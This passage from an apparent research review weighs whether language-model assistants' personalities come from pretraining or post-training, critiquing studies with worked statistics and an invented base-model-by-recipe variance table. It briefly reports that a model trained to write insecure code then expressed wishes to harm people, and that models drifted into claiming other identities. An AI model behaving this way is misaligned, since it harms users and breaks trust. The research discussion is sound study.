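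Two features of the experiment favour the base model as the explanation. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text, so "pretraining" here covers both. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. They checked that it recovered at least 85 percent of the original gain on a knowledge test, but that test does not measure whether LoRA changes a model's manner as much as full fine-tuning does.

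The results may not apply to traits either. A bias score is the difference between two answers, so anything that raises both answers equally cancels out. If fine-tuning made a model more agreeable in every reply, all 32 scores could stay the same.

### More pretraining on one kind of text

Pretraining many large models from scratch on different text would cost too much, so Wang, Zhuang and Liu (*Experiences Build Characters*, 2026) made 11 versions of one base model, Llama 3 8B, by continuing its pretraining on a different selection of text for each. Each selection was about 69 million tokens long, and one was court opinions and another classic literature. The researchers then gave every version a Big Five questionnaire of about 1,000 items, scored from 1 to 5. The table shows the original model and four of the 11 versions.

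| Further training text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Court opinions | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |
| Classic literature | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Technical questions and code | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Medical papers and Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |

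Wang and colleagues conclude, on limited evidence, that exposure to different text gives models stable personality profiles. All 60 scores lie between 2.75 and 3.46, near the middle of the scale, where a model with no consistent answers would also end up. The largest change from the original model is 0.42 points, about a tenth of the scale's range. By comparison, post-training shifted scores on the warmth scale by about a fifth of its range across 67 matched pairs.

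Some of the changes are probably noise. If the items divide evenly among the five traits, each score averages about 200 answers with a standard deviation of about 1.3, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.13. Only about a quarter of the 55 differences from the original are more than twice that, and most of those are in extraversion and neuroticism. Extraversion fell in all 11 versions, whether they were trained on fiction, law or computer code, so the drop is weak evidence about the effect of any particular kind of text. The original model may have scored high by chance, or any further training may push its answers toward the middle.

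The researchers also link traits to features of the text, such as the share of sentences that give commands. They write in their introduction that frequent commands drive extraversion, yet the version trained on mathematics, whose text had by far the most commands, scored 2.99 on extraversion, lower than the original model. With 11 selections of text, five linguistic features and five traits, some links will appear by chance.

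The 69 million tokens are only about a thousandth of 1 percent of the 5.9 trillion on which Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3. No post-training followed, so the study cannot show whether an assistant built from the "legal" version would differ from one built from the "literary" version.

### Installing a character

People often guess that an assistant is warm because its developer trained it to be. *The persona selection model* partly agrees, since Anthropic trains its Claude models to respond warmly. As an explanation of where character comes from, the guess assumes that the base model has no settled character because it learned from millions of authors, that the examples and rewards in post-training consistently show one character, and that the model learns this character from them rather than drawing on what it already knew.

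If this is right, shifts should be large wherever the base model had no clear tendency. Their direction should follow the content of the post-training data, and traits the data don't cover should not change. The same data should produce a similar character in any base model.

*Value Drifts* supports the prediction about direction, since WildChat and Alpaca moved the same base model to different stances, and each stance matched its dataset. The results for the 67 pairs also fit, if all developers train for friendliness but differ on whether an assistant may claim to be distressed. The prediction about uniformity is less well supported. In the synthetic experiment, identical preference pairs and the same algorithm raised opposition by 49 points in Llama and 23 in Qwen, even though both had been fine-tuned on the same data.

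Training can change traits that the training data doesn't address. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. The training examples never mentioned harming people, so this result is hard to explain if models learn only the traits in their data.

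### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, base their answer on three premises. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, because predicting a story or a forum thread requires predicting what the people in it will say. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The third premise, which matters most for predicting shifts, is that traits occur together, since the pretraining text contains many people who are, say, both careless with other people's security and unkind.

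Each training example counts as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a base model gives a weight of 10 percent to a patient adviser and 90 percent to all other possible speakers, and the adviser is ten times as likely as the others to write a certain courteous reply. The odds for the adviser start at 1 to 9. Training on one such reply multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 9, and a second raises them to 100 to 9, or 92 percent. Real training does not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the calculation shows how a few consistent examples could quickly change a model's default character. Training on the insecure code works the same way, by making a malicious speaker more likely.

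On this account, a model's default answer can shift a lot while what it can write changes little. Related traits should move together, including traits that don't appear in the training examples. Developers train on much the same web text and aim for the same role, so their assistants should resemble each other.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the characters in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They asked each post-trained model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer the same 240 questions in each role under five instructions. They averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis. The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models (correlations above 0.92). It runs from roles such as bard and ghost to reviewer and consultant, and the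 models' ordinary assistant replies lie almost at the consultant end. On the other directions, these replies lie in the middle range.

The researchers repeated the analysis on Gemma's base version and found nearly identical directions, which suggests that pretraining had already created them. However, the base model only processed role-play replies that the post-trained version had written. The result therefore shows that the base model can tell these characters apart when it reads them, but not how readily it would write like each one.

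Lu and colleagues found that pushing the models' activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim to be someone else. The activations also drifted that way without intervention when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed a model to reflect on its own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character. The drift also implies that post-training selects one character without removing the others.

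Marks and colleagues themselves report an experiment that is hard to explain with the selection account. They wrote a user message that offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model continue the message with the result. Heads meant a dice problem, which had ranked among the model's most preferred tasks in earlier tests, and tails meant planning a mass poisoning. The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while the base version gave about even odds. The result of a coin toss in a user's message should not depend on the assistant's character, so post-training must have changed more than which character speaks in the assistant's turn.

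Marks and colleagues accept that a strict version of the account, in which post-training only reweights what pretraining taught, is too strong, and they say that much longer post-training could weaken the account because it gives a model more chances to learn something new. The account is also hard to refute. If a model learned neutrality from WildChat, a defender can say that post-training selected a cautious chatbot, and if it learned support from Alpaca, an eager one. Only shifts in traits outside the training data clearly distinguish selection from installation, and studies of matched pairs rarely record which traits the data covered.

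### Differences that survive post-training

The third account starts from the differences between model families. Their base models have different architectures and learned from different text, which leaves tendencies that show in behaviour, sometimes only after fine-tuning. On this account, post-training is too brief or too narrow to remove these tendencies. This is compatible with selection, because post-training might select slightly different versions of the same assistant from two base models.

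If a model's traits depend mostly on its base model, post-training shifts should be small compared with the gaps between families, or should at least preserve the rank order of the model's traits, as happened with Gemma3-27B's values in Song and colleagues' comparison. The same data may move two base models in different directions. Models from one family should resemble each other even if their post-training recipes differ, and models from different families should remain distinct even if they share a recipe.

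The cross-tuning experiment is the best support for this, and it also shows why a base model's scores can mislead. OLMo and T5 both started near zero on belief bias, yet the sign of the bias after fine-tuning depended mostly on the base model. Itzhak and colleagues use the term latent bias for this difference, which the base models' scores did not show. They infer it from the fine-tuned models' scores rather than measuring it directly.

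*Value Drifts* suggests the opposite. Fine-tuning quickly changed the stances of all four base models, and WildChat consistently made them more neutral. Llama and Qwen responded differently to pairs that favoured opposition, but the data determined which way they moved.

Lu and colleagues found that the default assistants differ. Gemma's was closest to traits such as calm and methodical, Qwen's to traits such as pensive and educational, and Llama's to traits such as patient and diplomatic. These differences might come from pretraining or from the three companies' different post-training, and comparing finished models cannot separate the two.

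An ideal test of this account would vary the pretraining text and then apply the same post-training. Marks and colleagues cite one such study, by Tice and others, which added descriptions of AI systems behaving well or badly to the pretraining data. The resulting assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse, which shows that an effect of pretraining can survive post-training. But assistants learn that they are AI systems, so text about AI systems may have influenced them more than ordinary differences between collections of web pages would.

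### What the size of a shift can't show

The size of a shift does not reliably show whether post-training introduced a trait or the model inherited it from pretraining.

In the invented example of the patient adviser, suppose the adviser scores 4.5 on agreeableness and the other speakers average 3.0. The base model then averages 3.15, and after two training examples it averages about 4.4. That shift of more than a point would be among the larger ones on a five-point scale, yet the adviser's own score stayed at 4.5 and post-training changed only how often the adviser speaks.

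To find out whether a trait was absent before post-training, researchers need to check whether any prompt can make the base model show it. Lake and colleagues did something similar when they put a few examples in the prompt to get chat-like replies from the base Llama 2 7B. A large base model can imitate almost any character if the prompt describes it in enough detail, so how much prompting it needs is more informative than whether it eventually succeeds.

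A small shift in a model's average opinion can also hide a large effect of post-training. If a base model supports a policy half the time and opposes it the other half, and the post-trained model always declines to take a side, the average doesn't change even though post-training determined every reply. Stages can cancel each other out. In *Value Drifts*, fine-tuning on WildChat made replies more neutral, and preference optimization on UltraFeedback made them less neutral. Instruction data in midtraining can hide part of a shift too.

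### Crossing base models with recipes

An experiment can separate the three influences by putting each of several base models through each of several post-training recipes. Itzhak and colleagues' swap is the smallest possible version, with two base models and two recipes. The scores below are invented and show agreeableness on a five-point scale for three base models and three recipes.

| | Recipe X | Recipe Y | Recipe Z | Average |
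|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 3.7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Base model B | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Base model C | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Average | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Each score is the sum of four parts: the overall average, the effect of the base model, the effect of the recipe, and a remainder called the interaction, which is large when a recipe works differently on different base models. Model C with recipe Z scores 4.0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 4.5.

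Squaring each part and summing over the nine cells gives 0.06 for the base models, 0.54 for the recipes and 0.04 for the interaction, or 0.64 in total. The recipe therefore accounts for 84 percent of the variance, the base model for 9 percent and the interaction for 6 percent. This is the pattern expected under installation. If lasting differences between families were responsible, most of the variance should lie in the base models or the interaction. Selection is harder to test with a single trait, but if it is right, traits that the recipes never mention should vary along with those they do.

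Suppose each company uses only its own recipe, as usually happens. A researcher then sees only three combinations: A with X (3.7), B with Y (4.0) and C with Z (4.5). The assistants differ by up to 0.8 points, but the researcher can't tell from these scores whether the base models or the recipes are responsible.

Because the design compares post-trained models with each other, it also avoids the least reliable number in this field, the questionnaire score of a base model that can barely answer questionnaires. But it needs several training runs per cell. If repeated runs of the same combination have a standard deviation of 0.1, then even with three runs per cell, chance alone would produce an interaction about a third as large as the one in the example.

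*Value Drifts* fine-tunes four base models on two datasets, a design that could be used to divide the variance in stances between base model and data, but Bhatia and colleagues track each model's stances over time instead. The percentages from such an analysis would depend on which models and recipes were included. Bhatia and colleagues picked datasets with contrasting content, which makes a large effect of the data more likely, while Itzhak and colleagues made a large effect of the base model more likely by picking two whose fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. These choices may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies, and a table with more ordinary base models and recipes would show how much.
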